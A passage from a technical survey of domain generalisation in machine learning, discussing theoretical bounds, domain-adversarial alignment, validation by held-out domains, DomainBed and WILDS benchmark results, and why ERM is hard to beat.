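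Another way to promise less is to let the classifier decline to answer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that a guarantee for arbitrary shifts needs either structural assumptions or the option to abstain on some inputs. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) gives an abstaining algorithm that takes labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. For instance, it might decline to classify white cats when all the source cats are black. The algorithm has an absolute limit on mistakes, but it requires a sample of target inputs and a labelling rule that the source and target share, neither of which the relative guarantee needs.

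### Equal on the sources, different elsewhere

How much real survivors differ on a new domain is an empirical question, and evidence on it predates the 2026 theorems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar held-out performance on the training domain. An arbitrary detail such as the random seed then determines which predictor it returns. By contrast, when a shortcut improves source accuracy, as colour does for the cats and dogs, ERM consistently picks the shortcut.

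"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports results from training the same image network, ResNet-50, 50 times with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between networks. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. The paper also compares 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models performed about as well as one another on British participants, but their performance varied much more on others. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model for the British participants would have helped little with the others.

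Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a larger effect in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, they adapted one pretrained speech model to 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six seeds, starting each run from identical weights. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice. A larger model showed the same pattern with three seeds, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

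The same study gives some evidence on whether more source data narrow these differences. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequal error rates were across demographic groups. With 460 hours of similar, clean recordings instead of 100, this inequality varied 1.37 times as much between seeds. When they increased the data to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the seed had a weaker effect on most measures. This pattern fits the example of the shape and colour rules, where more images from the same sources never eliminate the colour rule but a source with different colours does. The evidence is weak, however, because volume and variety increased together in the last step, and a separate test of the two, with six seeds, was inconclusive.

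Outside image and speech recognition, *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports five decision policies that behaved identically when an agent had five jobs to complete but succeeded at different rates when it had more. Such differences also make methods harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical model of medical-imaging results, and claiming that one method outperforms another then requires more evidence.

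These experiments sample only a few survivors, all from one training procedure, so the worst survivor in the class may be much worse than any of them. But survivors need not diverge much if the target is close to the sources. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that under a small covariate shift, models that were close to the best before the shift remain so afterwards, within a slightly looser limit.

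Divergence is also only part of the problem. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of the 50 image networks by 56 points, more than 20 times the standard deviation between them. The networks shared most of that loss, so choosing a better one would have recovered little of it. A relative guarantee does not protect against a loss that all the survivors share, because the learner can fail as badly as they do and still satisfy the guarantee.

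## Does agreement among the sources say anything about the target?

Many methods for domain generalisation learn features whose distribution is the same at every source hospital, in the hope that it will also be the same at the fourth hospital and that a classifier built on those features will keep working there. The multi-source bounds seem to support this approach because they contain the largest divergence between any two sources, which a developer can measure and reduce.

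### Adversarial training with and without target data

The best-known method of this kind, the domain-adversarial neural network, comes from domain adaptation. As Sicilia and colleagues describe it, three networks train together.

1. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of features.
2. A task classifier predicts the label from the features, using labelled source examples.
3. A domain discriminator guesses from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target.

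The discriminator learns to predict which domain the features came from. The extractor learns features that keep the task classifier accurate and make the discriminator fail. If even a good discriminator does no better than chance, the divergence between the two domains' features is small, and so is the second term of Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

Domain generalisation provides no target inputs for the discriminator, so Matsuura and Harada proposed a version in which the discriminator predicts which source an input came from. Sicilia and colleagues point out that this version loses the original justification, because Ben-David and colleagues' bound contains the divergence between source and target but no divergence between two sources.

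The multi-source bound does contain one, but only because the last step of its derivation goes from the sources to the target by way of a reference distribution. The triangle inequality shows how much agreement between two sources really implies:

| d(P₁, T) − d(P₂, T) | ≤ d(P₁, P₂).

If two sources are nearly indistinguishable, the target is about equally far from both, but that distance can be anything from 0 to 2.

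### New features change every term

Once a network has learned new features, the bound applies to the distributions of those features, and λ becomes the lowest joint error any classifier can achieve using only those features. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) note in *Barycentric-alignment and Reconstruction Loss Minimization for Domain Generalization* that most methods treat λ as a constant while minimising the other terms.

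*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows why the joint error λ can rise. If two inputs with different labels receive the same features, no classifier using those features can tell them apart. Non-invertible features, from which the input cannot be recovered, may therefore raise λ, and they can never bring it below the best possible with the inputs themselves. Sicilia and colleagues summarise this as λ increasing whenever the features are not invertible, which is slightly too strong, since dropping an irrelevant measurement leaves λ unchanged.

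An example with cats and dogs shows how much can go wrong. Suppose one source contains photographs and the other cartoons, each with equal numbers of black cats and white dogs. The target contains photographs of white cats and black dogs. One network's features record ear shape, which looks different in photographs and cartoons, while another network's features record only colour. A classifier may assign any label to any feature value.

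| Term | Ear shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Source risk | 0 | 0 |
| Half the divergence between the sources | 1 | 0 |
| Half the distance from the target to the nearest mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Joint error | 0 | 1 |
| Bound | 1 | 1 |
| Actual target error | 0 | 1 |

Switching the network from ear shape to colour aligns the sources perfectly without reducing source accuracy. The part of the bound a developer can calculate falls from 1 to 0, while the target error rises from 0 to 1. If all the target's animals were brown instead, the colour network's distance term would be 1 and its joint error 0.5.

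To address this, Lyu and colleagues propose a bound whose last term does not depend on the features, but which adds the average error in reconstructing each input from its features, at the sources and at the target. This would penalise the colour network, since an image of a cat cannot be reconstructed from its colour alone. The reconstruction error can be measured at the sources, but we cannot measure it at the target, nor can we measure the distance between the source and target features. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that no method can overcome this without further assumptions about the unseen domain.

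### When domains differ in how common each label is

Perfect alignment can also do harm when the discriminator has target inputs. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound on the sum of source and target risks that applies when the label frequencies differ more than the features do:

R_S + R_T ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)².

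Here J_Y and J_Z are Jensen–Shannon distances, which measure how much two distributions differ. J_Y compares the label frequencies of the two domains, and J_Z compares their features. The errors must be larger when the features are closer.

A simpler argument covers perfect alignment with two labels.

1. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier built on them flags the same share f of patients in both.
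2. If a share p of source patients is ill, the classifier's source error is at least |f − p|. If a share q of target patients is ill, its target error is at least |f − q|.
3. The two errors therefore add up to at least |p − q|.

Suppose half the source patients and 10% of the target patients are ill. In both domains, the ill have a high level of a blood marker and the healthy have a low one, so the marker alone gives a perfect classifier. Another 40% of the target patients have a harmless condition that no source patient has. A feature that is 1 for patients with either a high marker or the harmless condition, and 0 otherwise, is 1 for exactly half the patients in each domain. Its distribution is therefore perfectly aligned, and it classifies every source patient correctly, so it meets both aims of adversarial training. At the target, it wrongly flags the 40% with the harmless condition,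 so its error is 0.4, the minimum possible under the argument. Replacing the marker with this feature reduces half the divergence from 0.4 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 0.4, so the bound stays at 0.4 while the actual target error rises from 0 to 0.4.

*On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2021) extends Zhao and colleagues' result to several sources. In its inequality, the difference in label frequencies between the pooled sources and the target is at most the sum of the square root of the source loss, the distances between the sources' features, the distances between the target's features and the sources', and the square root of the target loss. If training makes the source loss and the distances between sources small, but the label frequencies differ a lot, then either the target's features lie far from the sources'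 or the target loss is high.

Developers can check part of this in advance. If 30% of patients are ill at one source and 70% at another, perfectly aligned features force an average error of at least 0.2 across those two sources, which developers can measure on the training data. But they don't know the share of ill patients at the fourth hospital.

### The bound during training

Sicilia and colleagues examined how their bound changes during adversarial training. They proved that, for two samples and a smooth stand-in for the divergence, a gradient step of suitable size reduces the divergence if the loss is well behaved. This lowers one term of the bound but may raise another. As the sources draw together, their reference set can shrink and may lose the member closest to the target. Training also moves the target's features, which nobody observes, so the distance to the target could rise or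 fall.

They responded by adding a step that pushes the sources apart again. It alters half the training images in small increments so that the discriminator can recognise their domain more easily, while a penalty keeps the task classifier's predictions close to what they were. The table gives average accuracy over the four possible targets in each benchmark, with three runs per target.

| Network and benchmark | ERM | Adversarial alignment | Alignment with altered images |
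|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, PACS | 71.9% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-18, PACS | 78.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-18, Office-Home | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

Alignment helped most when sketches were the target, raising accuracy from 60.3% to 66.3% with AlexNet and from 66.0% to 70.0% with ResNet-18. On photographs it lowered accuracy by a point with AlexNet and made no difference with ResNet-18. Sicilia and colleagues also list another group's results for a different alignment method, which scored 2.5 points below ERM on PACS and 2 points below on Office-Home.

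The discriminator's loss rose between epochs 10 and 24, which suggests the source divergence was falling, as the theory predicts. The altered images then kept the sources easier to tell apart. Accuracy therefore improved both with a step that reduces the source divergence and with one that increases it. This fits the idea of a balance between the two, but it also means a low source divergence does not by itself indicate a good model. Sicilia and colleagues did not report the distance to the target or the joint error, and they assumed throughout that the joint error stays small.

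### Features that agree only at the sources

In *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (2026), Wang and colleagues try to separate helpful from misleading agreement among the sources. They divide features into three groups: invariant (the same in every domain), spuriously invariant (the same only at the sources, like the colour of the cats and dogs) and varying (different among the sources). They assume that the invariant features alone determine the label, and bound the target risk by five terms.

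| Term | Features concerned | What can reduce it | Does it require target data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted source risk | All | Ordinary training | Only for the weights |
| Distance from the target to a reference set | Varying | Alignment | Yes |
| Largest distance between two sources | Varying | Alignment | No |
| B × the largest total output that a classifier can produce from these features alone | Spuriously invariant | Augmentation | Yes |
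| Labelling mismatch | Invariant | Nothing the learner does | Yes |

Wang and colleagues prove that perfect alignment removes both distances, because no varying features remain. But if the sources now agree on a feature and the target does not, that feature has become spuriously invariant. Its effect then belongs in the term with B, which alignment alone cannot reduce.

B is the largest gap between the source density and the target density at any value of the spuriously invariant features. Wang and colleagues estimate it by dividing the possible values into regions and comparing the numbers of source and target examples in each. The estimate requires target examples, which a developer in domain generalisation does not have. It also requires features already sorted into the three groups.

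The paper also states that B lies between 0 and 1. Setting B to 1 as a worst case works for features with finitely many values, but it can fail for continuous features, whose density can be much higher than 1. For example, readings spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 have a density of 10.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that even knowing B exactly would not make the bound reliable. The task is to tell circles from squares, which are equally common in every domain. All squares are red and all circles are blue in the sources, and the colours are swapped in the target. The background texture varies between the sources, so alignment removes it. Half the shapes are red in every domain, so the colour distribution does not change and B is 0. The source risk, both distances and the labelling mismatch are also 0 for a classifier that relies on colour alone. The bound therefore puts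 the target error at 0, but Wang and colleagues calculate that this classifier gets every target example wrong.

The theorem is therefore false as stated. Its proof compares each group of features separately across domains, but here only the pairing of shape and colour changes. A corrected bound would have to compare the joint distribution of shape and colour at the sources with that at the target.

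### Widening the sources by augmentation

The idea behind the term with B does not depend on the faulty proof. If some training images show white cats, colour no longer predicts the label in every source, and a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes that can be seen in training. Domain augmentation creates such variety artificially. Wang and colleagues point out that it helps only if it changes a spuriously invariant feature. Random recolouring would break the link between colour and species, but blurring would not. Careless augmentation can also add unhelpful differences between the sources. Recolouring is safe only if colour does not determine the label, so the developer has to know whether it does.

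Wang and colleagues tested MixStyle, which blends the style statistics of images from different domains inside the network. They count each pair of blended sources as a new domain, so three sources give four domains if the method blends two of them and six if it blends all three. The number of training images stays the same.

| Benchmark | 3 domains (no blending) | 4 domains | 6 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
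| Digits-DG, four collections of digit images | 62.3% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| PACS | 75.1% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.0% | 62.8% |

The largest gain was on MNIST-M, a set of digits on colourful backgrounds, where accuracy rose from 37.0% to 63.7%. Photographs in PACS were already easy to classify and gained only 0.2 points. The domains in these benchmarks differ in style, which rarely affects the label, so blending styles suits them well. The results support augmentation that matches the shift, but they do not show that more artificial domains would help with a different kind of shift.

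A further experiment compared training with MixStyle, with alignment, with both and with neither. The alignment method penalised the Wasserstein distance between the sources' features. On seven of the twelve targets, each method narrowed the gap between target and training error, and the combination narrowed it most. However, a narrower gap may only reflect a higher training error. When the target was MNIST digits or Office-Home's product images, neither method alone changed the gap much. When the target was PACS photographs, alignment increased both the gap and the training error, so the target error must have risen too. Wang and colleagues suspect that alignment destroyed information about the objects' categories.

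They also measured how easily a classifier could tell the sources apart over 100 epochs of training. Under ERM, the measured divergence stayed at its maximum on all three benchmarks. Alignment reduced it, but invariant risk minimisation did not, because it optimises for a shared predictor rather than shared feature distributions. A maximal source divergence is enough to make the bounds vacuous. But disagreement among the sources does not imply failure on the target, since the version without blending in the MixStyle experiment classified 95.9% of unseen photographs correctly.

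### Do measured divergences predict target error?

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) tested the theory more directly in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained many networks and calculated about 40 measures for each, then checked how well each measure ranked the networks by target error. Their divergences compare source features with target features, so the test used information about the target that domain generalisation does not allow.

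| Measure | Rank correlation with target error |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the predictions on target inputs | 0.73 |
| Source error | 0.71 |
| Uncertainty of the predictions on source inputs | 0.60 |
| Distance between average features (Gaussian kernel) | 0.28 |
| HΔH-divergence, two estimates | 0.04 and 0.06 |
| HΔH-divergence plus source error, two estimates | 0.15 and 0.14 |

Source error alone predicted target error far better than the sum of source error and divergence did, although the sum resembles the bound more closely. Sampling noise explains some of this. When the researchers repeated the estimates on random subsets of the data, the average HΔH-divergence was only two to three times its standard deviation on rotated digits, and 9 to 15 times on VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections. The H-divergence, a simpler measure based on single classifiers instead of pairs, was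 about 22 times its standard deviation on both, but its correlation with target error was also only 0.05. Even this measure may be too noisy to compare networks, because small errors can hide the differences between them if the divergence is near its maximum for every network.

Most measures performed about the same on another 3,000 networks trained on VLCS with CORAL, a method that matches the means and variances of the sources' features.

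These correlations do not refute Ben-David and colleagues' theorem. It gives an upper limit on target error rather than a ranking, and it includes λ, which the sums in the table omit. But the correlations weaken the case for using divergence as a training objective. If the distance between source and target features hardly predicts target error, there is little reason to expect the distance between two sources to predict it better, since that distance does not involve the target.

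Low source error does not guarantee low target error either. Zhang and colleagues moved the parameters of an ERM classifier for handwritten digits away from their trained values and found that target accuracy could drop sharply while source accuracy stayed high. Their paper, *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, reports the same weakness in many other algorithms.

### When alignment should help

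Defenders of alignment can accept all these counterexamples and reply that they describe unfavourable conditions. If label frequencies are similar everywhere, Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is close to 0. If the sources are diverse, fewer misleading features are consistent across all of them. Sicilia and colleagues mention a variant of adversarial training that reweights examples to correct for different label frequencies, but without target data it can only balance the sources against each other.

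Phung and colleagues' experiments support this reply for targets close to the sources. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label between 60% and 100% of the time in each of seven sources, then trained networks with different strengths of alignment. On a target where colour matched the label 70% of the time, moderate alignment clearly improved accuracy, while very strong alignment reduced it. On a target where colour matched only 5% of the time, the network without alignment did best, though every network scored below 50%, worse than guessing. Phung and colleagues also prove that aligned sources can reduce the error from training on a finite sample. Alignment could therefore help on familiar kinds of data without indicating how far the target is from the sources.

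Random sampling gives a stronger reason to trust agreement. If a developer chooses a feature in advance and finds that it has the same relationship to the label at 29 randomly drawn hospitals, then with 95% confidence the relationship differs at no more than about 10% of hospitals. With only three hospitals, it could differ at up to 63%. Adversarial training weakens this argument because it searches a huge number of possible features for ones on which the sources agree. The search would probably have found agreement among the sources whether or not other hospitals agreed, so this agreement, like a low training error, is weak evidence about other hospitals. Adversarial training also aligns only the features, not their relationship to the label.

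None of these experiments measured every term of the bound for the same networks. A decisive test would train networks at several strengths of alignment, compare those with equal source error, and use labelled target data to measure each network's source divergence, distance to the target, joint error and target error. If the defenders are right, lower source divergence should go with lower target error when label frequencies match and the sources are diverse, and the relationship should weaken or reverse as those conditions fail. PACS and Office-Home have only four domains each, too few to establish this pattern, but a dataset that treats each person as a domain, such as the Amazon reviews, could provide more than a thousand targets.

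## Can held-out source domains stand in for the target?

A developer who cannot measure the error at the fourth hospital can train on two of the three hospitals that supplied data, test on the third, and use the result as a forecast of the error at the fourth. This measurement replaces the missing terms of the bound.

The tumour classifier from *WILDS* shows why held-out domains are appealing. Suppose the developer has labels from one unseen hospital, where accuracy was 78.7%, and wants to predict accuracy at the other, where it was 67.3%. A forecast based on the first unseen hospital is 11 points too high, while one based on the training hospitals is 29 points too high, so the held-out hospital is the better guide here, though still a poor one.

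### Leave-one-domain-out validation

Researchers usually hold out source domains to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the strength of regularisation. With three sources, the procedure works as follows.

1. Fix one combination of settings.
2. Train a model on two sources and measure its error on the third. Do this three times, leaving out a different source each time.
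3. Average the three errors.
4. Repeat for other combinations, pick the one with the lowest average, and retrain with it on all three sources.

If domains are random draws from a meta-distribution, the left-out source and the target are both fresh draws that had no influence on the model tested on them. For settings fixed in advance, Li and colleagues therefore describe the average as an unbiased estimate of the risk on a new domain. Strictly, it is unbiased for models trained on two domains. The final model trains on three and will usually do a little better, so the estimate tends to be slightly too high.

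Step 4 has the opposite effect, because the winning combination wins partly by luck and its average error is therefore too low as a forecast. Avoiding this bias requires testing on another domain that played no part in the choice. The retrained model also uses every source domain, so none is left to test it on. The three measured errors come from three other models, so they are evidence about the training procedure rather than about the classifier that the fourth hospital will receive.

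### What a few held-out domains can show

The developer could instead set some hospitals aside completely and test only the finished classifier there. The classifier passes at a hospital if its error is below a chosen limit, and we assume each hospital supplies enough patients to determine whether it passes. If the classifier fails at a share p of all hospitals, it passes at all n randomly drawn hospitals with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure share after n passes.

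| Hospitals passed, with no failures | Share of hospitals at which the classifier may still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A single failure raises the requirement. To get below 5% with one failure allowed, the developer needs 93 hospitals instead of 59.

Requiring three passes still limits how often a developer deploys a classifier that fails at the next hospital. If a classifier fails at a random hospital with probability p, the probability that it passes at three and then fails at a fourth is p(1 − p)³, which is at most 27/256, or about 10.5%. A developer who deploys only after three passes will therefore deploy a classifier that fails at the next hospital in at most about 10.5% of all attempts, including those that end without deployment. The 63% figure is for a harder question, how bad this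 particular classifier could be given that it passed.

Both figures hold only if the developer fixes the classifier before the test. Suppose the developer instead tries 20 candidates, each of which fails at half of all hospitals, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them passes at all three test hospitals is 93%. With 20 candidates, the developer needs 117 test hospitals to be 95% confident that every candidate that passes at all of them fails at no more than 5% of hospitals overall.

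The random draw matters even more, and nobody drew photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches at random from a population of image styles.

### Held-out domains or held-out examples

Developers use validation more often to choose a model than to forecast its error, and choosing requires only the right ranking. A method that needs less computation may be good enough for this. The developer holds back some examples from every source domain, trains on the rest, and chooses the model with the highest accuracy on the held-back examples. This accuracy is too high as a forecast for a new domain, but it may still rank the models correctly. The method also lets each model train on all the source domains, and it averages over thousands of examples instead of three domains.

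Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared the two methods on DomainBed, their software suite for testing domain generalisation on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time as the target and used the others as sources. As a reference point, they also used target data to choose the model, which they call oracle selection and do not regard as a valid way to compare methods. The table includes two alternatives to ERM, the alignment method CORAL and invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

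| Data used to choose the model | ERM, all seven datasets | CORAL, all seven datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples of the sources | 66.6% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Held-out source domains | 63.2% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Examples from the target | 68.7% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

Choosing models by held-out domains lowered ERM's accuracy by 3.4 points on average. About 2.1 of those points come from Colored MNIST, where colour matches the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time in the three domains. When the 90% domain is the target, the sources are the 80% and 10% domains, and each validation model trains on only one of them. It learns a rule based on colour that fails badly on the other. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so validation selects it instead. The same happens when the 80% domain is the target. When the 10% domain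 is the target, colour usually matches the label in both sources, and the chosen model is right about 10% of the time on the target. The average of 50%, 50% and 10% is 36.7%, exactly the accuracy that ERM obtained.

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the choice of method. They suspected that the 20 random combinations of settings DomainBed tries were too few to tune a deep network reliably. They therefore used linear classifiers on features from frozen image networks, or on raw pixels for rotated digits, so that only the strength of regularisation needed tuning.

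| Dataset (features from the larger network, except for rotated digits) | Chosen by held-out domains | Chosen by held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits (raw pixels) | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| PACS | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| VLCS | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Office-Home | 73.6% | 73.1% |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 97.2% | 95.3% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 45.4% | 38.8% |

Held-out domains did better in eight of eleven comparisons, five of which used a smaller network, and were never worse by more than 0.2 points. On Terra Incognita, where each domain is a camera location, selecting with held-out examples produced a far more flexible classifier, presumably because it could use the backgrounds of locations seen in training.

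Li and colleagues call this result decisive, and it is for linear classifiers with one setting to tune. But a deep network has many settings, and leave-one-domain-out averages are noisy. In a similar comparison that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had run for their 2020 preprint, CORAL's lead over ERM under leave-one-domain-out selection was 0.1 points, compared with 1.8 points in the published version. With three or four domains, selection on held-out examples may find the better network simply because it uses a steadier signal.

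That signal can also be consistently wrong. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports training checkpoints that did well on held-out source examples but poorly on the target. It attributes this to misleading correlations that the validation examples share with the training data. Ye and colleagues warn that source accuracy favours models that overfit the sources, and they prefer models that combine high accuracy with features that vary little between domains. None of these methods can help in their example with red and blue backgrounds, where a rule based on colour looks perfect on held-out examples, on held-out domains and on the measure of feature variation.

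### The benchmark record

For DomainBed's better-known result, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 networks to compare ERM with thirteen methods, giving each method the same pretrained network and the same search over settings. They concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average, whichever data they used to choose the model. In their own results, however, CORAL led by 1.8 points when they chose models using held-out domains, though they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM for any method. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by nearly four points.

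On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by ten points when models were selected using target examples, but by only half a point when they were selected using source examples. A paper that tunes on the target without disclosing it can therefore report a large gain that no developer who lacks target data could reproduce. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also treats such tuning as a leak of test information, and uses held-out source examples instead, though it acknowledges that they may not be the best guide.

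Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, then improved the ERM baseline. They tuned the length of training, the initial pretrained weights, and several ways of keeping the network close to those weights, all of which DomainBed had left alone. They also averaged the network's weights during training. They chose the training length using held-out source examples, then trained again with those examples included. With a 50-layer network, average accuracy on the five non-digit DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 68.1%.

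Other methods add less to a stronger baseline. MIRO, which keeps the network's features similar to those of the pretrained network, added 1.7 points to the old ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++. Some of MIRO's original advantage probably came from protecting the pretrained features, which ERM++ does more simply.

Sener and Koltun (2023) examined published results on nine *WILDS* problems in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*. CORAL had a smaller performance gap than ERM between familiar and new domains on seven of the nine problems, but ERM was more accurate on the new domains in seven of the nine. CORAL reduced the gap partly by doing worse on familiar domains. They therefore apply CORAL's penalty only where it does not raise the source risk, and report better results on *WILDS* than with CORAL alone. Specialised methods can thus gain something from domain labels.

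### Why ERM is hard to beat

One explanation is that ERM does generalise well. Gouk and colleagues support this with worst-case theory for randomly drawn domains. They consider covariate shift on its own, with a limit on the distance between domains, and with a limit ρ on how many times more common any input can be in one domain than in another. In all three settings, they find that ERM's excess risk shrinks about as fast as that of the best possible method.

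If every input on which a classifier errs is at most ρ times as common at the target as at the source, its target risk is at most ρ times its source risk. A classifier with a source risk near zero then also has a low risk at the target, even if all the data came from one domain. But source data cannot reveal ρ, which would have to be at least 9.6 for the tumour classifier at the worse of its two unseen hospitals.

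Zhu and colleagues attribute ERM's record to the benchmarks instead. They argue that in the standard image datasets, a single classifier is optimal in every domain. Sener and Koltun also assume that one model can solve all the domains they test on. The 2020 DomainBed preprint similarly says that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct labels.

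These explanations are compatible, since all three of Gouk and colleagues' settings assume a labelling rule shared by every domain, but their predictions differ when the relationship between input and label changes. On Colored MNIST, a small test of such a change, ERM scored 51.5% when the model was chosen using source examples, although a network trained on greyscale digits reaches about 73%. Twelve of the thirteen other methods scored about the same as ERM, between 51.4% and 52.1%. The exception, at 56.2%, adapts to a batch of unlabelled images from the new domain. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' argument that information about the domain helps under posterior drift, but marginal transfer learning, which also uses the new domain's inputs, scored only 51.4%.

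ERM may not find a labelling rule even when the rule holds in every domain. An ecologist could name the animals in Terra Incognita at any camera location, yet ERM reached only 46.1% accuracy on unseen locations when its settings were chosen by source accuracy. Choosing them with target data raised the figure to 53.0%, so ERM could produce better networks, but selection by source accuracy missed them.

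Li and colleagues suggest that many methods score about the same because they mainly change how complex the trained network is. They trained small networks on fixed features and plotted accuracy on unseen domains against a measure of complexity. Networks saved at different stages of a single ERM run covered about the same range of accuracy as eight different methods, roughly six points on PACS. This is a correlation across trained networks, so it does not prove that complexity causes the differences, but it suggests that stopping ERM at the right moment can affect accuracy as much as switching to another method.

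### Are benchmark targets still unseen after pretraining?

A held-out domain is a fair test of performance on an unseen domain only if it had no influence on the model. Almost every result above starts from a network that had already trained on a large collection of images. That collection may still include the domain that was held out of the later training, called fine-tuning.

The problem appears on PACS even with older networks. DomainBed's networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. When photographs were the "unseen" style and the sources were paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM scored 97.2%, compared with 79.3% to 84.7% on the other three styles. Photographs may be easier in any case, but they were also the style most common in pretraining. In *ERM++*, Teterwak and colleagues note that pretraining data are often closer to the target than the source data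 are, and that fine-tuning on sketches can make a network forget what it had learned about photographs. A high score on photographs then depends partly on retaining what the network learned in pretraining.

Zhu and colleagues reached 98.6% on PACS with pooled ERM by training a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on a web-scale collection of images and captions. PromptStyler matched this best result without using any source images, so a high score on PACS is no longer evidence that a model learned from them.

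With a transformer network, *ERM++* reached an average accuracy of 78.6%, against 61.1% for ERM. But ERM++ also started from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images, so better fine-tuning cannot account for all of the 17.5-point gain.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested how far successful domain generalisation depends on pretraining. They measured how well a pretrained network already matched each target image to its class name, then split the DomainBed images into well-matched and poorly matched groups. Recent methods excelled on the well-matched images, but every method they evaluated performed poorly on the others. How well the network had learned the relevant material predicted success better than whether the pretraining data contained similar-looking images.

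This is strong evidence that benchmark averages mix the ability to use what the model learned in pretraining with the ability to learn something new from the sources. It is weaker evidence of leakage in the narrow sense, where the test images themselves appeared in the pretraining data. A poor match can also mean that an image is ambiguous or hard for any classifier, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

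A developer who wants a good classifier should still pretrain on every relevant image available, since a broad collection may shrink the set of inputs that never occur in training. The two-worlds argument then applies to inputs found in neither the pretraining data nor the sources. But if the held-out domains resemble material on the web and the fourth hospital's slides do not, accuracy on the held-out domains will probably overestimate accuracy at the fourth hospital. A fairer test would use slides that no public collection contains.

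### Accuracy on the line

If models that do better on the sources also do better on the target, a developer can choose the model that does best on the sources without estimating any hidden term. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this pattern across many kinds of model and many shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted distribution. Once both axes were rescaled, the points often lay close to a straight line, regardless of architecture, amount of training data or length of training. The relationship was tighter than domain adaptation theory would suggest.

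*An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* reports a strong correlation between source and target error, which fits this pattern. Sener and Koltun's finding also fits, because CORAL was less accurate on both familiar and new domains.

A simple model shows when to expect such a line. Suppose labels are +1 and −1, and each image has a shape score and a colour score. At the sources, each score equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The average colour score is half the label at one target and the opposite of the label at another. The shape score is generated the same way in every domain. A classifier uses the sign of some combination of the two scores as its predicted label.

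| Combination | Sources | Target where colour is half as informative | Target where colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape + colour, with irrelevant noise that doubles the spread | 76.0% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| Shape only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Shape + colour | 92.1% | 85.6% | 50.0% |

Source accuracy ranks the three classifiers correctly when colour is half as informative in the target as in the sources, but when colour's relationship to the label reverses, the classifier with the highest source accuracy does no better than guessing. Using colour improves target accuracy as long as colour keeps more than about 41% of its strength. If models differ only in how much irrelevant noise they contain, plotting their target accuracy against their source accuracy gives a straight line in both cases, but the line is flat for the reversed target, so higher source accuracy doesn't predict higher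 target accuracy there.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about real benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift can test whether a model relies on misleading correlations, and show that source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive relationship under those conditions. In most popular benchmarks, they do. The misleading correlations remain useful in these benchmarks' target domains, so results on them cannot show whether avoiding such correlations would help. This is another reason for ERM's good record, since a method that discards colour will do worse than ERM wherever colour still helps.

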